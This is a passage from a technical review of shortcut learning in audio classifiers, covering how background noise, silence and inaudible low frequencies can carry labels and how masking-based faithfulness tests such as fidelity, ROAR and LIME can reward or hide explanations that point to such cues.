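The control would not detect every artifact. They counted a moment as quiet only if its total level was more than 80 decibels below the recording's maximum possible level, so a recording with a louder hum would have contributed nothing to the test. The control would also miss the distinctive distortion that equipment can add to loud sounds, because it disappears when nobody is playing. Still, the control addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, and most of the clinical speech studies that Jouaiti and Ma review had no comparable control.

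### Removing steady noise before training

Denoising gives some indication of what kind of background carries the label. Liu and colleagues and Jouaiti and Ma both used a spectral gating program, which estimates a noise level for each frequency row of the spectrogram and turns down the cells that fall below it. Liu and colleagues used the version for stationary noise, which keeps each row's threshold the same throughout the recording. A steady hum falls below the threshold, while louder and briefer sounds pass through.

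Liu and colleagues denoised the recordings, scaled them all to the same maximum volume and trained new networks on the result. The table gives their accuracy before and after:

| Collection | Part of the recording | Original | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | complete | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Pitt | participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Pitt | silence | 98.9% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | complete | 81.0% | 80.7% |
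| Mandarin | participant's speech | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Mandarin | silence | 57.3% | 58.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed in the Mandarin rows, where it should also have fallen if the processing had damaged the speech. The 15-point loss on complete Pitt recordings therefore suggests that networks trained on the originals were benefiting from the recording conditions. This is stronger evidence than the silence result alone, because these classifiers also had the speech available. However, Liu and colleagues changed noise and volume together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

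Published results fit the same pattern. Liu and colleagues list accuracies of up to 94.2% for earlier studies that used the original Pitt recordings. Two research competitions later distributed versions with the noise reduced and the volume equalised, and the audio-only systems that Liu and colleagues list for those versions scored between 72.9% and 79.2%.

In Jouaiti and Ma's experiments, denoising had mixed effects. It reduced the non-speech scores on TORGO and UCLASS by about 0.2, as one would expect if steady noise carried much of the information. But on MDVR-KCL, with one set of hand-designed features, it raised the non-speech score from 0.52 to 0.87. That collection had only about seven test speakers, so the increase may be due to chance. Or denoising may have left traces that the classifier learned to detect, since a gate removes more from a noisy recording than from a clean one.

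Loudness features had dominated the classifier's decisions on TORGO, so Jouaiti and Ma scaled all recordings to the same average level. This had little effect. The non-speech score was still 0.92, and the classifiers relied on different features instead. Removing one recording cue may therefore lead a classifier to use another.

### Running the trained classifier on the background alone

Experiments that train a new classifier do not show what the original one learned. A more direct test is to run the classifier that people would use on clips without the target sound. If it has learned only the target, its predictions should be no better than guesses.

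Liu and colleagues did a version of this with the Pitt corpus. They trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelling each interviewer clip with the diagnosis of the person being interviewed. The network was right 83.1% of the time. The equivalent figure for the Mandarin collection was 64.1%. An interviewer may speak more slowly or simply to someone with dementia, which could account for some of the accuracy in both collections but would not obviously explain why the Pitt result was so much higher.

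Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals*, applied the test to classifiers they trained to recognise individual chiffchaffs, tree pipits and little owls by their calls or songs. These birds tend to stay in one territory, so recordings of a particular bird usually have the same trees, traffic and neighbouring animals in the background. Researchers normally throw away the parts of field recordings where the bird is silent, but Stowell and colleagues kept them as a test set.

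Stowell and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen clip of a bird a higher score for that bird than it gives a randomly chosen clip of another bird. Guessing gives 50%. On background alone, the AUC was close to 70% for chiffchaffs when the training and test recordings were a day apart, and at chance for pipits recorded weeks apart. The longer delay could plausibly explain the difference, since vegetation and other animals' activity change over a season. But the species, places and amounts of data also differed, and the researchers note that the effect must depend on the habitat too.

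A response to background alone does not prove that background affects decisions about ordinary clips. Suppose a classifier for recordings of birds in a barn adds up evidence and outputs "unhealthy" if the total is above zero. A cough adds 6 and its absence subtracts 6, while a running fan adds 1 and a silent one subtracts 1. If the developer cuts out all bird sounds and the software treats the cough evidence as missing, adding 0 instead of subtracting 6, the fan alone determines the output. In an ordinary clip, the total is +7 or +5 with a cough and −5 or −7 without one, so the fan never changes the label.

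### Swapping the background

The earlier experiments that trimmed silence from fake-speech test files kept the target sound and changed what surrounded it. The main comparison in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) did the same. For four of five target sounds, the same classifiers did better with an added context sound than without it. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for studying how changes to both training and test data affect a classifier's scores.

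Stowell and colleagues mixed each test recording of a bird with a background recording from another bird's territory. A classifier that had learned the song should still recognise the singer. Performance fell sharply only for chiffchaffs recorded within one year and classified from plain spectrogram features. In the tests across years, it rose very slightly. Over all species and conditions, the fall was not statistically significant.

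An unchanged AUC can hide smaller effects, because a classifier's probabilities may shift without changing the order of the clips. Stowell and colleagues therefore also measured how far the added background shifted the probabilities, and found a shift in every case. The chiffchaff classifier with plain features failed both tests, whereas some other classifiers, like the barn classifier in the example, responded to the background without losing accuracy.

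### Mixing backgrounds as a remedy

Applying the same operation during training can make a classifier more robust. Stowell and colleagues mixed every training recording with background from each of the other birds. This multiplies the size of the training set by the number of birds, which was 13 for the larger chiffchaff collection. The method needs no change to the classifier and uses recordings that field researchers usually already have.

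In the chiffchaff experiments, Stowell and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that mixing reduced how much the output probabilities moved by 58%. Switching from plain spectrogram features to features learned from the data reduced it by 40%. Both changes also improved the AUC, although the improvement from mixing was only just significant (p = 0.048). Adding a separate "background" class to the training data had no clear benefit. When mixing was combined with learned features, the sharp fall for chiffchaffs disappeared, and recognition of the birds improved in most cases without a matching improvement on background alone. Recognising chiffchaffs from one year to the next remained hard, with an AUC of about 60%, partly because these birds change their songs.

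Mixing weakens the correlation between bird and background, but it may not remove it. Suppose there are 13 birds with equal numbers of recordings. Before mixing, a classifier that recognises the background can identify the singer from it alone. After mixing, each clip contains the singer's own background and that of one other bird, so a classifier that recognised both could narrow the singer down to two birds but would need the song to choose between them. If either the singer's background or the other bird's were consistently louder, the classifier might not need the song at all.

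With only two classes, the method can work better. Suppose a developer mixes every unhealthy barn clip with background from healthy clips, and every healthy clip with background from unhealthy ones. If the fan runs in all the unhealthy clips and none of the healthy ones, it will be audible in every mixture and will no longer predict the label. Keeping the unmixed clips in the training set would restore part of the correlation, because the fan would be in all the unhealthy clips but only half of the healthy ones. The developer also has to match the loudness of the added fan to the original, or the classifier could learn to use the difference in loudness.

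### Filtering out sound that nobody can hear

A background cue may also lie outside the range of human hearing. In *Analysing Scattering-based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) examined classifiers that appeared to recognise musical genres very well. The classifiers were trained on GTZAN, a standard collection of 1,000 half-minute music clips in ten genres. Their input features described the energy in a series of frequency bands, some below 20 hertz, the usual lower limit of hearing.

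Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues removed sound below 20 hertz from the test clips and checked that they could not hear the difference. One genre classifier's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 31.6%. Classifiers with more elaborate features lost less, but their accuracy still fell by between about 19 and 37 percentage points. The filter left everything a listener would use to judge genre, so these classifiers were not recognising genre as a listener does.

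They also trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple thresholds, using only the features below 20 hertz. It classified 60.4% of clips correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. But GTZAN contains repeated and distorted clips, as well as many clips by the same artists. When they removed 70 faulty clips and kept each artist's work entirely in either the training or the test set, the tree's accuracy fell to 22.5%. The inaudible sound had therefore probably helped the tree mostly to recognize particular recordings or artists, rather than genres.

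Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019) ran a larger follow-up, *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, in which they trained 3,840 classifiers with 12 sets of features and eight learning methods. Filtering reduced the average performance of classifiers that used the suspect type of features by 41% to 57%, depending on the feature set. The reduction was at most 4% for each of the other feature sets. Common features such as those on the mel scale often leave out the lowest frequencies, so a classifier that uses them cannot pick up the cue. Whether a collection produces a shortcut can therefore depend on the input format.

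In the follow-up, filtering reduced the share of hip-hop clips that the classifiers recognised by only 5.5% on average, compared with 37.2% for jazz. This is a reason to doubt that the classifiers were using deep bass as a legitimate sign of genre, which would be most plausible for hip-hop. Filtering also changed which methods performed best.

### Building the correlation on purpose

Researchers using existing recordings seldom know exactly how strongly each background is associated with each label. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) avoided this problem by mixing target sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, church bells or thunder. The background was always 8 decibels quieter than the target, which is typical of noisy everyday surroundings. Two annotators removed unconvincing mixtures, leaving 16,378 five-second clips.

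The experiments concern few-shot classification, in which a system must learn new classes from a few labelled examples. The system received one or five example clips per class and then had to label new clips. The target sounds came from the same classes in two conditions. In the matched condition, each class had the same kinds of background in the new clips as in the examples. In the changed condition, the new clips could have backgrounds that had accompanied other classes.

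Abu Ayoub and colleagues tested dozens of combinations of network and classification method. A network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the method uses these lists to assign a class. The table shows accuracy with matched and changed backgrounds when the systems had five examples per class. Conv64 and ResNet12 are small networks that learned from SpurAudio itself, while CLAP is a large one that its developers had already trained on other sounds:

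| Method | Conv64 | ResNet12 | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 75.8% → 63.1% | 79.4% → 68.6% | 95.5% → 87.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 65.2% → 59.2% | 76.2% → 65.0% | 95.3% → 86.6% |
| Distance to class average | 71.9% → 61.2% | 79.3% → 68.9% | 95.3% → 87.0% |
| Label propagation | 56.6% → 54.6% | 60.8% → 57.7% | 97.4% → 95.7% |

Large networks were more accurate overall, but most methods still lost considerable accuracy when the backgrounds changed. The worst pairing of a large network and a method lost almost 19 points. Losses were usually smaller with one example per class than with five, and a few methods lost nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that several examples with related backgrounds make the background look like part of the class. Losses also grew as Abu Ayoub and colleagues made the background louder.

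A further test kept the backgrounds in the example clips but removed them from the clips to be labelled, to check whether the systems were using the background or were only hindered by it. If the background were only a hindrance, accuracy should have been highest on these clean clips. Instead, it was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with matched ones, so a matching background evidently helped.

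### Length and direction

Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain many of the losses geometrically. The list of numbers for a clip can be thought of as an arrow with a length and a direction. The team found that changing the background mostly altered the arrow's length, while its direction still reflected the target sound. A method that compares the distance between arrow tips would therefore make mistakes.

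Suppose the average arrow for coughs has length 10, and the average arrow for pig sounds has length 6 and lies at an angle of 30 degrees to it. A new background shortens a cough clip's arrow to length 6 without changing its direction. The distance from its tip to the cough average is 10 − 6 = 4, and the distance to the pig average is 2 × 6 × sin(15°), or about 3.1. The method would label the clip "pig", even though its arrow points in the same direction as the cough average. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it would correctly label the clip "cough".

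The Conv64 results fit this explanation, since the cosine method lost 6 points and the dot-product method almost 13, but the results in the other columns do not. With ResNet12, the cosine method lost slightly more than the dot-product method, and Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that background changes direction as well as length in that network. They maintain that length is the main problem for large networks, but the cosine method did no better than the dot-product method on any of the four large networks they tested. Length alone is also a poor explanation for the dot-product losses. Shortening a clip's arrow multiplies its score for every class by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same unless the classifier adds a separate constant for each class.

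Label propagation lost the least accuracy on the large networks, between 1.5 and 2.6 points. It assigns classes to all the new clips together, using their similarity to one another as well as to the examples. It is therefore more practical for a researcher labeling a large batch of recordings than for a barn monitor that must classify each clip as it arrives. On the small networks, its starting accuracy was far below that of the other methods.

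Many of SpurAudio's backgrounds, such as sirens and church bells, are not steady. The experiments are strong evidence that classifiers can depend on background sound in general, but they do not show whether a constant hum is more or less harmful than a changing sound of the same loudness.

### Unnatural clips and unsuspected sounds

All of these experiments use clips that differ from ordinary recordings in more than one way. Joining stretches of silence, for example, creates abrupt transitions that don't occur in ordinary recordings. If a new classifier is trained on such clips, the transitions matter only if they differ between the classes, perhaps because one group pauses more often. An existing classifier was not trained on them and may respond unpredictably. A chance-level result on background alone also doesn't prove that a classifier ignores the background, since it might use the background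 only when the target sound is present.

Swapping the background can make a clip noisier, as it did when Stowell and colleagues added a second background without removing the first. Extra noise can drown out a faint song, so even a classifier that ignores the background would be expected to lose some accuracy. A fairer comparison would add background from the bird's own territory to one copy of the clip and background from another territory to a second copy. SpurAudio comes close to this, because its matched and changed clips have backgrounds of the same relative loudness.

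A new background can also cause errors in a classifier that uses the fan only as a reference. Such a classifier subtracts a band containing only fan noise from the band containing the calls, which works if the fan is equally loud in both. If a developer swaps in a fan that is twice as loud in the call band as in the reference band, half of the call band's fan noise remains after the subtraction. The remaining noise changes the output, even though the classifier never used the fan as a sign of illness. Swapping in several different fans would help to distinguish a shortcut from a reference, because a shortcut should move the output towards the label that went with each fan in training.

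Filtering can exaggerate how much a classifier learned from a cue. In the 2016 music study, the main classifier was a support vector machine, which judges a clip by its similarity to stored training examples. The filter changed all the low-frequency features at once, making every test clip unlike the stored examples. Accuracy could fall for that reason even if those features contained no information about genre. The results on the cleaned-up collection suggest that this happened to some extent. The decision tree reached only 22.5% accuracy there using inaudible sound alone, yet filtering out that sound cut the support vector machine's accuracy from 55.0% to 22.4%. Training a second classifier on filtered clips would show how accurate a classifier can be without the cue.

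Researchers can remove or swap a sound only if they already suspect that the classifier relies on it. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 study that their procedure does not uncover unknown confounders, and that nobody can guarantee none remain. The cue they found in GTZAN was inaudible, so listening to the clips would not have revealed it. They found it by working out which frequencies each of the classifier's features covered.

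## Why faithfulness tests reward an explanation that marks the fan

A faithful explanation mask can point to a cue that nobody suspected. Developers usually check faithfulness with a masking test, in which they remove the marked part of a clip, or keep only that part, and measure how the classifier's output changes. If the classifier relies on the fan, a mask that marks the fan noise can do very well on this test.

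### Five masking tests

Let p be the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts for a clip. Let k be its confidence in that same class when it receives only the marked part of the clip, and r its confidence when it receives only the rest. Paissan and colleagues use all five tests below, and Madabushi and colleagues use all but input fidelity. Both teams average the results over many clips.

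| Test | Formula | Plain reading | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | p − r | confidence lost by removing the marked part | higher |
| Input fidelity | share of clips where the marked part alone gives the same class | whether the marked part is enough for the decision | higher |
| Average increase | share of clips where k > p | how often the marked part alone makes the classifier more confident | higher |
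| Average drop | average of max(0, p − k) / p | share of the confidence lost by keeping only the marked part | lower |
| Average gain | average of max(0, k − p) / (1 − p) | rise in confidence, as a share of the largest rise possible | higher |

The division in the last row matters when the classifier is already confident. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is small, but it is half the largest possible rise, so it counts as a gain of 50%.

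The names vary between papers. Paissan and colleagues call the first test "faithfulness on spectra" and describe it as a drop in the classifier's raw score, before the squashing function turns it into a probability. Madabushi and colleagues use "faithfulness" for k.

### No term for the task

The reason a mask of the fan scores well can be set out in three premises:

1. The classifier's confidence depends on the hum of the fan.
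2. The mask marks the hum.
3. The test measures only how much the confidence depends on the marked part.

The mask therefore gets a high score. The formulas use only the classifier's outputs and counts of those outputs, so the score doesn't depend on what a cough sounds like or on whether fans accompany sickness on other farms. It doesn't depend on the clip's true label either, because the tests use the class that the classifier predicts.

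Adding the true label to the test would not help, because the label shows only that the birds are sick, not which sound in the clip is the evidence. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) masked parts of recordings and measured the detector's error rate against the true labels. In a collection where the fan accompanies sickness, removing the fan would raise the error rate of a classifier that relies on it, as well as lower its confidence.

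Some explanation methods are designed to score well on faithfulness tests. Paissan and colleagues train a network to draw masks that keep the classifier confident in its own decision when it hears only the marked part, and make it unsure when it hears only the rest. On recordings of everyday sounds with added noise, the classifier chose the same class from the marked part alone for 42% of clips, compared with at most 33% for the other methods they tried. This advantage is partly due to the training, which optimizes something similar to what the tests measure. If a classifier relied on the fan, the same training would push the masks towards the fan.

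### Two classifiers, one score

Suppose a classifier combines evidence from two sounds. Let a be 1 if the fan is running and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if there is a cough and 0 otherwise. The probability of "unhealthy" is

p = σ(−3 + 5a + 2c)

where σ is the squashing function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The weights mean that this classifier relies mostly on the fan. For a clip with both sounds, the sum is 4 and p is 0.982. The table compares a mask that covers exactly the fan with one that covers exactly the cough:

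| | Fan mask | Cough mask |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence without the marked sound | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| Fidelity | 0.713 | 0.101 |
| Confidence in the marked sound alone | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Same class from the marked sound alone | yes | no |
| Drop | 10% | 73% |

The fan mask does better on all three tests. The increase and the gain are zero for both masks because nothing in the clip counts against "unhealthy". Suppose the clip also contains contented chirps that lower the sum by 3. The confidence is then 0.731 for the full clip and still 0.881 for the fan alone. The fan mask now counts towards average increase and has a gain of 56%, while both measures stay at zero for the cough mask.

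Exchanging the two weights gives p = σ(−3 + 2a + 5c), a classifier that relies mostly on the cough, as it should. Removing the cough lowers p by 0.713, and removing the fan lowers it by 0.101. The cough mask now gets every score that the fan mask got before, so a developer cannot tell from a fidelity of 0.713 which of the two classifiers produced it.

### What an auditor wants

One could object that the test is right to reward the fan mask, because someone auditing the first classifier wants to find out that it relies on the fan, and the mask reveals this. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used explanations to uncover spurious correlations in audio. A test that gave the fan mask a low score would lead auditors to choose methods that hide the problem.

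The objection is correct about what a faithfulness test should measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such tests should not use correct answers supplied by people, because we need explanations of a model's wrong predictions as much as of its right ones. Comparing each mask with a veterinarian's marking of the coughs would break this rule. If the classifier relies on the fan, a mask that falsely marks the cough would score higher than one that faithfully marks the fan.

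Bolaños and colleagues compare explanations with human annotations of when the target event happened. This is a reasonable way to choose an explanation method if the classifier relies on the target event, but it would mislead if the classifier detects the fan instead.

Measuring how much the explanations help their users would not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier's decisions by highlighting parts of the text. The system highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

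A high faithfulness score, such as a fidelity of 0.713, is evidence that the mask marks something the classifier uses, but whether the classifier deserves trust also depends on what the marked sound is. Madabushi and colleagues found that fidelity hardly separated injected noise from genuine signals in poultry recordings. They complain that masking tests validate a classifier's reliance on such noise instead of flagging it.

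The same mistake can affect comparisons between explanation methods. A method with higher average fidelity on barn recordings may just be better at finding the fan. That makes it a good tool for an audit, but the sounds it marks may not be signs of disease. A high score for a fan mask doesn't prove a shortcut either, since the classifier may use the fan only as a noise reference.

### When steady noise gets a low score

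So far we have assumed that the fan mask removes the whole hum. Real masks usually mark a limited number of cells, but a hum that runs throughout the clip occupies a great many, so a mask can remove part of the hum and still leave a hum behind.

The first classifier has weights of 5 for the fan and 2 for the cough. The mask might remove the fan from only some of the frames and leave the cough untouched. If the classifier averages over time, removing half of the fan's frames lowers *a* from 1 to 0.5. If it takes the maximum over time, *a* stays at 1 as long as the fan remains in a single frame.

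| Share of the fan's frames removed | Fidelity with averaging | Fidelity with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.042 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.164 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.420 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.713 | 0.713 |

Removing the cough lowers the score by 0.101. With averaging, a mask has to cover more than 40% of the fan's frames to lower the score by more than that, although the cough may take up only 4% of the clip. With the maximum, the mask has to cover all of the fan's frames. A developer who compares small masks of equal size could therefore conclude that this classifier relies mostly on coughs.

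Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*. They added Gaussian noise, a steady hiss, to a randomly chosen stretch of each speech recording and trained a network to detect whether a recording contained it. A standard explanation method produced an importance map that clearly highlighted the noisy stretch, but such maps typically had poor fidelity because masking left some noise that the network could still detect. The hiss lasted for only part of the recording, so a fan that runs throughout would be even harder to remove.

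Their remedy is to fill in the mask. In a second experiment, on detecting computer-generated speech, they removed whole phonemes (the individual sounds that make up words) instead of scattered cells. For one of their networks, which detected voices made by a program called FastSpeech2, this raised the fidelity from about 0.001 to 0.35 with one common explanation method.

However, removing random phonemes already gave 0.27, so most of the improvement came from removing solid blocks of sound rather than from the explanation's choice of blocks. For a second speech program, Tacotron2, the figures were about 0.00001 for the original map, 0.10 for the filled-in mask and 0.037 for random phonemes, so the choice of phonemes mattered more there.

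Fidelity can also be low because the classifier has another cue. If both weights in the example are 5, the confidence is 0.999 with both sounds and 0.881 with either one removed. The fidelity of the fan mask falls from 0.713 to 0.118, even though the fan's weight has not changed. The squashing function is nearly flat close to 1, so most of the drop in the raw score doesn't show up in the confidence. Measuring the raw score would solve this, because removing the fan still lowers it by 5.

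It would not solve the problem for a classifier that outputs "unhealthy" whenever it detects a cough, the fan, or both. Removing the fan from a clip with a cough would not change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently.

### Clips unlike any in the training data

Masking also creates unnatural recordings, as filtering did with the music clips. Setting a stripe of the spectrogram to zero leaves a band of complete silence, which never occurs in a working barn. This silence may itself lower the classifier's confidence.

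Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in image recognition in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified about 77% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a plain average colour replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random. New networks trained on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.5%. The degraded photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

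The marked part of a recording can be replaced with silence, random noise or something else. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) describes the masked recording as a mixture in which each cell either keeps its original value or takes a replacement from a second recording, called the fill.

The choice of fill can change an explanation a great deal. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) examines a method that blanks out segments of a recording and measures how the classifier responds. For all eight recordings in the experiment, the method produced explanations that overlapped little across five kinds of fill, including zeros and random noise. The classifier was the same each time, so at most one of the conflicting explanations for a recording could be fully right.

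A fill that resembles the training data should make the masked clip less strange. Grinberg and colleagues replaced the marked moments with random noise as strong as the original recording, because the developers of their detector had trained it on recordings with added noise. Random noise would be a poor choice for testing a mask of the fan, because it is also a steady sound, and a classifier that responds to the fan might respond to the fill too.

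In *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023) warn that removing components can add artifacts that affect the output unpredictably. They therefore report the median fidelity over all clips, which a few extreme values cannot distort. They also check that confidence falls less when they remove the same number of components at random from those their method rates as less important. The median helps if removal disturbs only a few clips, but not if it disturbs nearly all of them in the same way.

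### Removing the cue and training again

Hooker and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, which they call ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 10% or 50%, with a plain average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
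4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

The new network was trained on altered pictures, so the alteration is no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels probably contained information that the network needed. Training varies from run to run, so the researchers trained five networks for each setting. The full study needed 540 altered sets of pictures. Several popular explanation methods were no better than choosing pixels at random, while two that combine many noisy maps did much better.

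They also tried ROAR on a toy problem with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. The useless features shared noise with the informative ones, so they probably acted as suppressor variables. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until three quarters of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

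ROAR works less well when a network relies on a shortcut. In the earlier barn example, a fan detector is right 95% of the time and a cough detector 93%. Suppose the masks mark the fan perfectly, and a developer removes the fan from every clip and trains a new network. The new network learns to detect coughs and reaches 93%. Accuracy falls by only two points, so a completely faithful explanation gets a ROAR score close to zero.

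Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant cues are gone, and recommend removing increasing shares of the input to look for a sudden drop. They also note that the retrained network is not the one the explanations describe. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the data. In the barn, the result would still be useful to the developer because it would show that a network can learn the task almost as well without the fan.

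Even that result depends on removing the fan without leaving a trace. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class. Removing the fan leaves a blank stripe across the spectrogram, which in this barn would appear in 95% of the unhealthy clips and 5% of the healthy ones. The new network could detect the stripe instead of the fan and keep its accuracy of 95%. The developer would wrongly conclude that the fan had contained no useful information.

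The shape of the mask can also distort the scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the classifier, but the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR.

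They then blurred the importance maps from common explanation methods, which makes the removed areas more solid. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. These experiments used photographs, but random phonemes gave high fidelity in the work of Gupta and colleagues, which suggests that sound has a similar problem. A full-width stripe might therefore score well partly because it is solid.

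### Different tests, different rankings

Even with perfect removal and no unnatural inputs, two reasonable tests can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example. It has one model, one input with four features, and three explanations of the same output. They compare three criteria:

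- Infidelity measures how badly the importance values predict the change in the model's score when features change. In the example, the features change one at a time.
- Sufficiency is the score lost by keeping only the marked features. It resembles average drop, without the division.
- Comprehensiveness is the score lost by removing the marked features, which makes it the same as fidelity.

The model's score for the full input is 20. Each explanation gives every feature an importance value, and the two features with the highest values count as marked.

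| Explanation | Marked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first. Explanation A gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. This can happen because the features interact, so the effect of removing two together is not the sum of their separate effects. Adding a feature still never lowers the model's score.

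A steady sound can produce the same kind of reversal. For the earlier classifier with weights of 5 and 2 that takes the maximum over time, a mask of the cough has higher fidelity than a mask of the fan in only a tenth of the frames. Removing the cough lowers the classifier's output by 0.101, while removing the fragment of fan noise doesn't change it, because the fan is still audible in the other frames.

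But if the classifier receives only the fragment of fan noise, it still outputs "unhealthy", with a confidence of 0.881. If it receives only the cough, its confidence is 0.269 and the class changes. The fan mask therefore scores higher on input fidelity. Both results are accurate. The classifier does not need any particular tenth of the hum because any tenth is enough to trigger the label.

Grinberg and colleagues found such disagreements on real recordings when they compared four explanation methods for a fake-speech detector. On the ASVspoof 2019 test recordings, GradientSHAP did best when they replaced the highest-scoring moments with noise, and it also had the highest average gain. Their own method, GATR, had the best input fidelity, average increase and average drop, but the lowest average gain.

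They chose GATR by a majority vote across the tests, but the result depends on which tests are included. Four of the six scores come from multiplying the recording by the importance map, which keeps mainly the marked part, so a method that does well on that operation has an advantage.

Another of their tests used recordings in which only some stretches were fake. GradientSHAP gave the fake stretches less importance than the genuine ones, while the other three methods did the opposite. GradientSHAP's apparent failure is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the detector might have been using something in the genuine stretches. Comparing the maps with the known location of the fakes assumes that it was not.

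Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a mask could mean either that the output depends on the marked features or that those features are enough to produce it. Which meaning to test depends on how the explanation will be used. A farmer who wants to know whether an alarm would have gone off without the fan needs a test that removes the fan noise. A developer who worries that the fan could set off an alarm in a healthy barn needs a test that keeps only the fan noise.

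The purpose of an explanation also determines what should replace the removed part. Shanklin and colleagues use as a case study the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse a loan application. A method proposed by a bank finds the reasons for a refusal by replacing the applicant's details with those of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the approved applicant should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to explain where the application fell short.

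For the barn, the natural reference is the same clip with the fan switched off, rather than one with a blank stripe.

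## Which explanation methods can show a constant sound

Most explanation methods divide a clip into stretches of time, bands of frequency or single cells of the spectrogram, and score each one. Noise from a fan that runs throughout the clip is present in every stretch of time, so a mask over time cannot separate it from the other sounds. A mask over frequency can, because the noise occupies only some of the frequencies.

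The earlier classifier that relies mostly on the fan shows how much the units matter. Its raw score for "unhealthy" is −3 + 5a + 2c. Assume that it averages over the clip, so that removing part of a sound removes the same share of its contribution. Suppose the spectrogram has 500 frames and 128 frequency rows, the fan fills 16 rows, and a 0.2-second cough fills 64 other rows. The fan contributes 5 to the score and the cough 2, divided among the units as follows:

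| Units | Fan | Cough | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 time segments | 0.1 in every segment | 1 in each of 2 segments | cough |
| 8 frequency bands | 5 in one band | 0.5 in each of 4 bands | fan |
| 64,000 cells | 0.0006 in each of 8,000 cells | 0.0016 in each of 1,280 cells | cough |

All of these scores are correct, but only the scores for frequency bands rank the fan first. A mask of the two highest-scoring time segments, or of the highest-scoring 2% of cells, would mark only the cough, which would be plausible but misleading.

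Frequency bands cannot isolate every constant sound. The feeder and heater noise in the Mississippi barn, for example, would add something to every band, just as the fan adds something to every time segment. A frequency mask also cannot separate a fan from a bird call in the same band.

### Cutting the clip into pieces

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only the classifier's outputs. Bolaños and colleagues use a version for sound that works as follows:

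1. Cut the clip into segments of a tenth of a second.
2. Make about 3,000 altered copies, replacing 20% to 40% of the segments in each with zeros or random noise.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its raw score for the class it chose originally.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts this score from which segments are intact.
5. Read the importance of each segment from the simple model.

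If the simple model is linear, its weights are the importance values. For the barn clip, they would be 1.1 for the two segments with the cough and 0.1 for the rest. If the classifier took the maximum over time instead of the average, the fan's hum would get no weight, because every copy would still contain more than half of it.

Bolaños and colleagues got their best results by replacing the linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A forest's importance values add up to 100%, so they show only each segment's importance relative to the others. If a classifier used only the fan, each of the 50 segments would get about 2%, however strongly the fan affected the score.

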